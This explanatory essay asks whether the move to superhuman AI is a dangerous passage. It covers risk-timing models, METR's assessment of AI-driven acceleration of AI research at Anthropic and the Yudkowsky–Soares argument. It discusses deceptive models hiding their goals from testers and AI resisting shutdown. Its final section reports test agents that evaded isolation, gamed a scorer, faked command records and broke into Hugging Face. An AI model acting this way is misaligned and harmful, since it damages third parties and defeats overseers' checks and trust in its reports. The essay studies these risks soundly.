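# Is the transition to superhuman AI a dangerous passage, and should anyone hope for it?

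## What it means to call the transition a dangerous passage

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. No such system exists yet, but many AI researchers expect one. The transition is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence and society adopts it. Some people think this period will be among the most dangerous that humanity ever lives through, but that life afterward could be much better than it is now. To call the transition a dangerous passage is to say that it is short, risky and worth getting through.

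Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), writing about national security, define superintelligence in nearly the same way, as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The breadth matters, because a chess program can beat every human without threatening anyone. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's future, explained the worry by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are fairly intelligent, but they live at the mercy of humans, who owe their position to mental rather than physical abilities. If machines surpass people in those abilities, it is no longer obvious who controls the future.

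AI research is intellectual work, so a good enough AI could help build its successor, which could then do the research faster. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine far cleverer than any human could design still better machines, and that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge used the word *singularity* for the point after which machine-driven change becomes too fast and too strange for people to foresee. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. A weak form of the loop already exists. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in January 2026 that AI did 90% of the programming behind the products of the AI company Anthropic, including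 its AI models.

Good predicted that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, *provided* it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The work of meeting that condition, or something like it, is now called alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and conduct what its developers and society intend.

If that work fails badly enough, the result could be an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Ord described two cases besides extinction to Fitch: a collapse so complete that the survivors live as foragers forever, and a "world in chains", where a totalitarian regime takes global power and can never be removed. People usually learn to manage a danger by getting it wrong a few times first. They couldn't try again after an existential catastrophe, so they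 have to argue from probabilities that no experiment can measure.

### Amodei's version of the image

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay that describes the transition as a dangerous passage. Its central image comes from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which a panel asks an astronomer who may represent humanity to an alien civilization what single question she would ask the aliens. She would ask how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves. Amodei thinks humanity has now reached that stage. He writes that it is about to receive "almost unimaginable power", and he doubts whether its institutions are mature enough to handle it.

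(Adolescence is a loaded comparison. It ends by itself, nobody can skip it, and nearly everyone comes out alive and more capable than before. All of that would be good news if it held for AI, and the comparison gives no reason to think that it does.)

Amodei uses his own term, "powerful AI", for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. Its developers could run millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. To show why this would be dangerous, he asks the reader to imagine a country of 50 million such geniuses appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, and to think about it as a national security adviser would. The adviser would worry about five kinds of risk: AI systems with hostile goals of their own, people who use AI to cause mass destruction, rulers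 or companies that use it to seize power, mass unemployment and extreme concentration of wealth, and the indirect effects of so much change at once.

AI has moved a good way towards that description since he wrote it. In January, Amodei said that the best models were "beginning to make progress" on unsolved mathematical problems. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, working with the company's model Claude. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checkers the next day. The public version of Claude is strong well outside pure mathematics. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and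 Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the newest model designed three working electronic devices from scratch before its release, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, and helped engineers finish software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. It also turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. No public model is superintelligent, since that would take the same superiority in nearly everything, but today's models are far more capable than the chatbots of several years ago that made arithmetic mistakes.

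### Four claims in one

To call the transition a dangerous passage is to make four claims: that the danger falls mostly within a short period, that few courses of action lead safely through it, that life afterward is safer and better, and that human choices affect the odds of getting through safely. Each claim could be true even if the others are false, and people who reject the description usually reject one specific claim.

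People who use the image of a dangerous passage differ widely on how long it lasts. Amodei's lasts years, perhaps a decade. Ord's lasts centuries, with humanity edging along a narrow ledge from the invention of the atomic bomb until at least a few hundred years from now. The record of forecasts is also a reason for caution. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century. Vinge's window still has about four years to run, and Amodei allows that AI may not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagines. There may also be no clear moment at which the dangerous part begins, as Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written on these questions for over two decades, points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He treats superintelligence as a single launch only to keep his models simple. The reality could be a long run of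 small advances and deployments, which might be just as dangerous but would make it hard to say whether the passage had started.

Amodei thinks few courses lead safely through the transition because precautions against one danger worsen another. Democracies that build AI slowly and carefully may fall behind autocracies. Governments that watch everyone to stop a terrorist with a home-made virus may become autocracies themselves. He writes of having to "thread the needle", but in the same essay he says humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively and carefully. These claims are in slight tension, since good odds suggest the way through is not so narrow, and he doesn't quantify either claim.

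Getting through the transition safely may take more than aligning AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. In those years people would face many decisions that are hard to reverse, about new weapons, who controls the AI, the rights of digital beings, and who owns resources in space. Even perfectly aligned AI could help a small group take power. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore object to a view they find common among people who expect superintelligence, that humanity will lose control forever if alignment fails and AI will solve all the other problems if it succeeds. If they are right, humanity could solve alignment and still fail at another of these problems a year later, or end up with a future that is tolerable but much worse than it might have been.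 Describing the transition as a passage with one good exit and one bad one leaves out these outcomes.

The hope for life after the transition rests on what superintelligence could do if it worked as intended. Bostrom expects cures for all diseases, therapies that reverse ageing, and help in avoiding wars and countering new bioweapons. Amodei promises a "hugely better world". But the world could become better without becoming safer, or the reverse. A rich and healthy civilization might still live with weapons that any angry person can make. A world dictatorship might protect everyone effectively from such weapons, but it would be Ord's world in chains. Vinge, who was an optimist about technology in general, thought that the era after the singularity could be "pretty bad", and that physical extinction might not be the scariest possibility.

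On Amodei's and Vinge's view, people choose how to go through the transition but have no real say in whether it happens. Amodei writes that the outcome will depend on "our character and our determination as a species", but he also calls the passage inevitable. He considers the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, untenable because rivals would carry on. Vinge argued thirty years earlier that if the singularity can happen it will, since every advance in automation gives somebody an edge, but that people still set the initial conditions. He compared this to starting an avalanche, where a small push matters a great deal and it may not be clear which push is the right one.

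That restriction is a large part of what the critics dispute. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads both Amodei's essay and Bostrom's paper as arguments for accelerationism, the view that AI progress should go as fast as possible or faster than it does now, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. The label fits Amodei only loosely, since he asks for regulation and limits on chip exports, and wants democracies to use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. But Häggström has a point, because anyone who believes that the passage is unavoidable and leads somewhere wonderful has little reason to delay it. Good drew that conclusion explicitly, writing that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine *early*.

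### Three rival pictures

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold that superintelligence would almost certainly doom everyone if anyone built it, and that there is no safe way through the transition, at least for a very long time. They advise a global ban. Others regard AI as a normal technology that will spread through the economy over decades. They expect no short period of exceptional danger, and they think ordinary regulation and correction of mistakes will be enough. A third group doubts that the danger will ever end, because each new technology may add its own risk to the existing ones. They think humanity should plan for permanent vigilance.

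Some of the disagreements are shallower than they look. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after what he presumes would be a very long delay. If so, they too favour a passage, but a much later one with far better preparation. Someone who thinks of AI as normal technology could change their mind within a year or two if the loop of AI building AI visibly sped up. The doubt about whether the danger ends is harder to settle by observation, because no one can see what comes after the transition until it has happened.

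### Transition risk and state risk

Whether humanity should hurry, wait or slow down depends on how the danger relates to time. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with distinguishing two kinds of risk. A *state risk* accumulates for as long as a condition lasts, while a *transition risk*, which Bostrom calls a step risk, is one people incur once, by going through a change.

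Standing nuclear arsenals are a state risk. If, for illustration, they bring a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe in any given year, that is their hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the disaster happens given that it has not happened yet. The total risk is then about 1% over ten years, 9.5% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. It grows with time even if the yearly risk stays constant, so it is sensible to leave such a state as soon as one safely can.

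Suppose that switching on the first superintelligence carries a 5% chance of catastrophe, and that there is no risk afterwards. Humanity faces that 5% once, whether in 2030 or in 2050, and delay lowers it only if people use the time to prepare. If each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk, ten years of work would reduce it from 5% to about 1.7%.

Waiting for safer AI lowers the transition risk but prolongs a civilization's exposure to state risks, such as the risk from its arsenals. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* calculates the best time to launch given this tradeoff. In the model, the chance of survival is the chance of surviving until the launch multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well. The best time to launch is when another year of waiting would remove as much transition risk as it adds in state risk. If the state risk is 0.1% a year and the transition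 risk falls by a tenth each year, that time comes when the transition risk has dropped to about 1%, since a tenth of 1% is 0.1%. If the transition risk starts at 5%, the wait is about sixteen years.

Nobody should take the sixteen years as a recommendation, because every input is a guess and the model leaves out everyone who dies of ordinary causes during the wait. The model also assumes that a successful launch ends the background risk for good, so it takes as a premise the claim that life is safer beyond the passage. Without that premise, there is much less reason to launch at all. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom judged in *Superintelligence* that the state risks of a world without advanced AI are low compared with the step risk from AI. This favours taking time, provided that people use it well.

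The dangers on Amodei's list do not sort neatly into the two categories. AI systems with hostile goals look mostly like a transition risk. He expects hidden flaws in training to be especially likely to show up as systems go from weaker than humans to stronger, because they can suddenly do many more things, including deceiving their testers. Amodei also fears misuse: once a great many people have easy means of killing millions, one of them will sooner or later do it. This creates a hazard rate that begins during the transition and continues every year until defences catch up, if they do. Nuclear weapons followed this course. They took a few years to invent, and the arsenals still exist eight decades later.

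## How AI that does AI research shortens the time for correcting mistakes

After 1945, governments had decades to negotiate treaties, set up hotlines and build safer nuclear warheads. They may have much less time to learn from their mistakes with AI, because AI now does part of the research that produces better AI. If AI keeps speeding up this research, people will have less and less time to test each generation, regulate it and repair its faults before the next one arrives.

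### How the loop works

An AI researcher thinks of a change to how a model learns, writes the code, tries it on a small model and reads the results. If the change helps, the lab uses it in the next large training run. Anthropic has sometimes called such improvements "compute multipliers" because they get more ability out of the same computing power (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

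AI has taken over this work in stages. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes people copying snippets of code from chatbots starting in 2023, then coding agents that wrote whole files, and now agents that run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. The company uses each new model to work on the next one. If the new model produces better ideas, or is cheaper to run so that the company can use more copies of it, the next improvement takes less time to find.

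Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean a later stage in which an AI system designs and develops its successor with no human help, and writes that "we are not there yet". But AI can speed up AI research long before it replaces the people doing it. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, raised this point in response to a risk report that Anthropic issued in February. METR (2026) accepted the report's conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, but objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of a large acceleration *before* full automation.

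### Why the loop might speed up or fade

Better AI finds improvements faster, but improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Which effect wins depends on the returns to research. Call these *r*: the number of times AI performance doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles once. In the simplest case AI does all the research, the supply of computing power stays fixed, and nothing else gets in the way. Then

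growth rate of A = c × A^(1 − 1/r)

where A is AI performance compared with today's (so A starts at 1) and c is today's growth rate. If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as AI gets better. If r is exactly 1, growth stays constant, and if r is below 1, it fades.

Suppose the first doubling of performance takes twelve months, after which AI does research twice as fast. With r = 2, the second doubling takes about 1.4 times as much work as the first, and at twice the speed that is 8.5 months. With r = ½, it takes four times as much work, which is 24 months even at twice the speed. The gap widens quickly:

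| Doubling of performance | Time if r = 2 | Time if r = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 96 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 192 months |
| All five (32 times better) | under 3 years | 31 years |

(Taken literally, the equation with r = 2 makes AI infinitely good after about 41 months. That can't happen, so something must stop the growth before then.)

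MacAskill and Moorhouse use the Xerox 914, a photocopier from 1959, as an example of a feedback loop that fades. It saved researchers trips to the library, including those designing Xerox's next photocopier, but the loop it started died out almost at once. For software, however, they cite estimates that doubling research effort generally more than doubles performance, and they give an AI software loop a roughly even chance of accelerating. They expect it to level off eventually, but perhaps only after very large gains, because language models need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain does.

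The simple equation leaves out computing power, which researchers need to test their ideas. Economists often assume that labour and equipment matter equally, in which case progress is proportional to the square root of each. Doubling the labour on the same computers then makes research only 1.4 times as fast, which removes the acceleration in the r = 2 example. The second doubling still takes 1.4 times as much work, but AI does the work only 1.4 times as fast, so every doubling takes twelve months. To restore the acceleration, the lab has to keep adding computers or learn more from each experiment.

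Some experiments also take a fixed amount of time. If a project spends a quarter of its time waiting for training runs that nobody can shorten, even infinitely fast thinking makes it at most four times as fast. A clever researcher might need fewer runs, which would raise this limit, but it's hard to say by how much.

For these reasons, speeding up labour speeds up AI progress by much less. Cotra estimates that labour at an AI company would have to go about ten times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a best guess that a fourfold speed-up in labour would make progress 1.75 times as fast. Both figures depend on guesses about how well labour can substitute for computing power.

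### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast a century's progress within a decade even if the software loop does not accelerate. The world's human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while on the trends they describe, the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year and the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these two trends would allow 25 times as many AI researchers of the same quality every year.

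As long as AI contributes little to research, growth in its contribution barely affects the total. But if AI one day contributes as much as all human researchers together, and both keep growing at their current rates, total research effort will be about thirteen times as large a year later. Human research effort alone, growing at 5% a year, would take more than fifty years to increase that much. Even without a feedback loop, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI research effort to grow by a factor of a hundred billion over a decade if current trends continue until they reach physical limits such as the electricity supply. With a feedback loop, their estimate is a factor of ten quadrillion.

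Only some of the extra research effort would turn into new technology. Much of it would go into ever harder problems, and some fields would lag because they depend on slow or expensive experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than drug development or high-energy physics. Their conclusion is fairly robust because it needs only a small part of the growth in research effort to produce inventions, but it assumes that AI reaches parity with human researchers.

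"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" compresses the century after 1925 into ten years to show what a decade of such rapid change would be like. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if he and his colleagues had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course.

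People don't speed up when technology does, so they have less time to respond to each invention. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the compressed century to one of normal length, with the same inventions, in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. In 2020 a key US meeting on authorising the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after Pfizer announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. AI advisers could help people decide faster, but people would still have to read the advice, argue about it and vote.

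Most institutions learn by trial and error, which is harder when technology changes faster. Suppose a legislature needs two years to notice a fault in AI systems and pass a law against it. If technology moves ten times as fast, the law will come after twenty years' worth of change at the old pace, and the systems it was written for may no longer exist.

### What METR found at Anthropic

AI researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them are hard to trust as evidence of whether the loop has started. In a trial in early 2025, METR found that software developers took 19% *longer* over their tasks when they used AI. METR (2026) concluded from talking to participants that developers are probably faster with today's tools, but flaws in the follow-up experiment made its data very weak evidence of how much faster. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent reported working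 three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

Counting code has similar problems. Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. METR (2026) calculated that eight times the code means about 2.8 times the research if researchers used to spend half their time coding and the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

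METR therefore looked at the models themselves in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They took no payment. They did not test Anthropic's unreleased models and had only records and scores for them.

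The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score. Since October 2025 that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was also "around twice" the earlier pace, though it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

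The doubling is uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The estimate also depends a good deal on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump in ability and no lasting change of pace. The index covers well-specified tasks, for which success is easy to define, and METR is unsure how well it reflects broader abilities. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that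 matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

Outsiders cannot check METR's best evidence, so they have to take its word for the most important part. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR writes that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could speed up other AI developers. That reason is sensible, since publishing how to do AI research faster would make the problem worse. Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

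### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes *or expects* progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. Faster progress due only to more computing power or other inputs would not count.

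Anthropic's public risk report of August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. The unpublished version, which METR read, was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate slightly under two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the unpublished version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's models of July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

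In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw no redacted material, concluded on November 6 that Anthropic already had. Later that month, Anthropic amended the filing to say it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said it was not relying on observations of its current ones.

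So the announcement is mostly a forecast. It still has value, because the policy allows for forecasts and a warning is more useful before the event than after it. But Anthropic had forecasts, among other things, redacted from METR's assessment, so hardly anyone outside the company can judge this one. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in closing the loop. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company tells investors that doing so is the core of its business plan, and that it will lose to its rivals otherwise.

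There is already little time to correct mistakes. METR published its doubts about the July 15 models almost four months later. If Anthropic's models were improving at twice the old pace, they would have made more than seven months' worth of earlier progress in that time. The people who did this check were unusually well informed, with inside access to the company and its data, and a legislature or a court would take far longer.

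### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case against a sudden transition in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that a new method changes little until companies build products with it, people adopt the products, and organisations rearrange their work around them. Each of these steps can only happen so fast. Factories took nearly forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work inside them. Hospitals are rightly slow to adopt AI, because mistakes there hurt people. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, society will have time to find and fix the faults in AI, as it did with earlier technologies.

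They are sceptical about AI research too. The number of papers on AI doubles in less than two years, but they doubt that insight grows nearly as fast. Researchers crowd around whatever idea is popular. For decades the field neglected neural networks, which underlie all of today's leading models. A million AIs doing research, having learned from the same papers, might crowd around popular ideas even more.

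Evidence from 2026 supports part of this. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". AI's greatest successes have also come in work that can be checked quickly and easily, such as mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof. Much other work, such as finding a new way to run a hospital, can't be verified by computer.

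The strongest part of the argument is that technology spreads slowly, but this applies less to an AI company using its own models for research. It needs no regulator's permission and has no factory to redesign. AI could therefore improve very fast inside a few companies while most of the economy hardly changes. Slow adoption would then protect hospitals from bad AI for a while, but parliaments and regulators also adopt technology slowly, so they would fall further behind the companies they oversee. In a joint statement in late 2025 with the team behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should look out for one.

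### Bottlenecks and money

Even if METR's numbers are right, the acceleration may not continue. Labour may have been the easiest part of research to speed up. If so, once AI can produce ideas and code with almost no effort, researchers will spend most of their time waiting for computing power, and further gains in intelligence will help very little. The square-root rule may even overestimate the speed-up, since it assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing power. Electricity and chips are also limited. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that the largest training runs can grow only by another factor of about 10,000 before they reach such limits, probably well within a decade.

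*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR looked for signs of this and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is real evidence against an immediate slowdown, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. It is weak evidence about what happens after another tenfold speed-up in labour, when the demand for experiments would be much greater. Diminishing returns also still apply, so by Cotra's reasoning, AI has to help more each year just to hold progress at its new pace.

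Others think the trend is driven mostly by spending. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010 because companies kept paying for it. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026 at the time of writing. Anthropic alone has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, by Mowshowitz's count. With spending like that, AI would improve quickly even if it contributed nothing to its own development, and progress would slow if investors lost patience.

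This explains much of the past decade's progress, but it explains the recent change of pace less well. METR is confident that the acceleration at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training compute, which is the first thing extra money would buy. Money may have helped in other ways, and METR thinks factors besides AI probably played a part in late 2025. Its 80% share for AI is a guess, and the reasons for it are not public. But better AI also earns more money, which pays for more computers, so part of what looks like a rival explanation is a slower version of the same loop.

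METR's result surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Researchers still disagree about what comes next. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of the *AI 2027* team and Ege Erdil, who is much more sceptical of a fast transition. Kokotajlo sees a chance of over 50% that an intelligence explosion before 2029 will make AI more competent than any human expert, and he expects superintelligence next year. Erdil puts the chance of such an explosion at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. They agreed that even a 20% chance is high enough for civilisation to need a plan.

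## How the transition could end in catastrophe

A fast transition would be deadly only if something also went badly wrong and people failed to stop it in time. Leaving aside a seizure of power by a small group, the main fears are that AI systems will pursue goals nobody intended, that people will use AI to kill on a huge scale, and that AI will push governments into war. Each of these disasters would take several steps, and people could prevent it by blocking any one step.

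### The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) makes the best-known case that humanity would lose control of superintelligence. It concludes that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, but doesn't say when this would happen. The argument has six premises.

The argument begins with the fact that developers *grow* AI systems rather than design them. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers until the system's answers score better. Engineers understand training, but they mostly don't know what the resulting numbers do, so when a model misbehaves there is no faulty line of code to correct. Hardly anyone disputes this. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, are trying to work out what the numbers do. If they learned to read a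 model's goals reliably, developers could catch a model with bad goals before it did any harm.

Training for difficult work also produces systems that behave as if they want things. Yudkowsky and Soares mean this only as a description of behaviour. A chess program defends its queen without having feelings about it. Training on long tasks rewards systems that try another way when the first one fails, which makes them persistent. Developers could avoid this by building only AI that answers questions. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) doubts that they will, because personal assistants, military robots and trading systems all work better when they can act on their own, and customers pay for that.

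The argument depends most on the premise that an AI's goals will differ from those its developers intended. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Sugar gave our ancestors energy, so natural selection favoured those who liked sweet food. Their descendants like the sweetness itself, and now make sweeteners, such as sucralose, that provide no energy. Someone who knew only what natural selection favoured could not have predicted this. Training likewise favours behaviour that developers approve of, but many different goals could produce that behaviour. The differences may show only when the system has options it never had in training.

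The comparison with evolution is imperfect. Evolution has no intentions, while developers choose the training material, look at the result and try again. The AI's goals may also not have to be exactly right. A superintelligence that cared about people in a slightly odd way might still leave them a decent world. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even slightly wrong goals would be fatal, and this is probably the step in their argument that the most readers reject. Their reason is that a very powerful system would push those goals to extremes that no human has considered.

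Next, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans would be in the way of nearly any goal an AI might have. Energy, computing power and not being switched off are useful for almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. People could switch the AI off or build a rival to it, and they use land and energy that it could use for something else. It could destroy them without hating them, as builders do the ants under a construction site. They doubt that it would keep humans as workers, trading partners or even pets, because it could make better versions of all three. This step of the argument fails if the AI's goals are modest enough that it can finish its work and stop, or if it cares about people even a little.

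Yudkowsky and Soares then claim that humans would lose the fight. They don't claim to know how a superintelligence would win, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to the best chess program without being able to predict any of its moves. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei similarly thinks that his country of geniuses would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it tried. Critics point out that even a superintelligence would need time to build factories and run experiments, and that other AI systems might defend people.

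Finally, humanity gets only one try. Developers can test an AI while it is too weak to take over, but they need to know how it will act when it is strong enough, and by then they can't correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't repair after launch. If abilities grow gradually, each generation should reveal a good deal about the next one, but people will have less chance to learn from this as AI research speeds up.

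An argument with six premises is weaker than it seems when read. If each premise is 90% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is only 53% likely. But if each is only two-thirds likely, the conclusion is still about 9% likely, which is alarming when the conclusion is that everyone dies. A reader needs to find at least one premise that is very probably false to be reassured.

### Is the argument too theoretical?

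Amodei thinks the argument is too neat. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he writes that people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often "clean-sounding stories" turn out to be wrong, and that a decade of work with messy AI systems has made him sceptical of this "overly theoretical mode of thinking". He objects that the argument rests on an unstated assumption that the system has one narrow goal, which it pursues with perfect consistency. Anthropic's researchers find something much more complicated. Models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and personalities because they learn from a huge amount of human writing.

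Amodei disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether catastrophe is the normal result of building superintelligence, but he agrees that it could happen. He thinks an AI with a complicated personality can go wrong in stranger ways. It might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or reason its way to some extreme moral conclusion.

Häggström calls Amodei's reply a mixture of "it's complicated" and appeal to authority. He writes that nobody ever denied there are complications, and that Amodei should explain anything he has learned in the laboratory that makes the dire predictions likely to fail *in humanity's favour*. Häggström also thinks it is uncharitable to describe the argument as a proof that AI will "inevitably" destroy humanity.

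Yudkowsky says he talks about an AI that wants only paperclips because it is easier to explain, and that an AI that wants paperclips and staples would be just as dangerous. Adding more goals doesn't help much, because the AI soon satisfies the easy ones and spends the world's remaining resources on whichever goal can always be pursued further. On this view, people survive only if the AI's goals include their welfare in the right form.

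Häggström is right that messiness is no comfort by itself, since a system that is hard to predict may turn out worse than expected as well as better. But Amodei does offer one real reason for hope, which is that a language model starts from billions of pages that humans wrote, whereas evolution started from nothing like human values. If the model's goals begin close to ours, they need less change to match them. However, human writing also contains plenty of ambition and deceit, and later training on difficult tasks may change whatever the model learned from it.

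Testing may not show whether an AI system is safe, because a system that knows it is being observed can behave well until the observation ends. Amodei has said in a podcast that if a country of geniuses existed in a data centre, "we would know it". Häggström replies that a misaligned superintelligence would probably be aware enough of its situation to hide its goals, its intelligence or both.

### What AI systems did in 2026

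In July 2026, AI agents attacked real targets in two incidents without anyone asking them to. The larger one began when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. The test's makers estimate that they unintentionally made this impossible for 30% to 40% of the programs. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave one another messages.

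METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were only trying to pass a test. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, writes that they took only four hours to find a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to check their methods, so they set out to fool it, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

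The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Of the 533 that were already active on the message board, over 90% quickly joined in anyway. Some ruined their own chances of passing to get information for the others, and "recruiters" pressed more agents to do the same. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those METR had, contain faked records, in which an agent appears to run one command but really runs another. The fakes METR found were small and obvious tests. The agents mostly wanted to deceive the scorer, and Greenblatt says they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans.

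Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. It was one of the two models whose agents took part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it misled the investigators. The agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Those questions matter most for predicting what a stronger system would do.

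Even so, the incident fits the premise about persistence uncomfortably well. About 95% of the agents involved came from a research model that OpenAI calls the "highly-persistent internal model". The incident also shows instrumental convergence on a small scale, since the agents broke into another company's servers to get information they thought they needed for a passing score. But their goals did not reach far beyond the test. Most of the activity died down when a large share of the runs ended, and METR describes nothing resembling a plan to escape human control for good.

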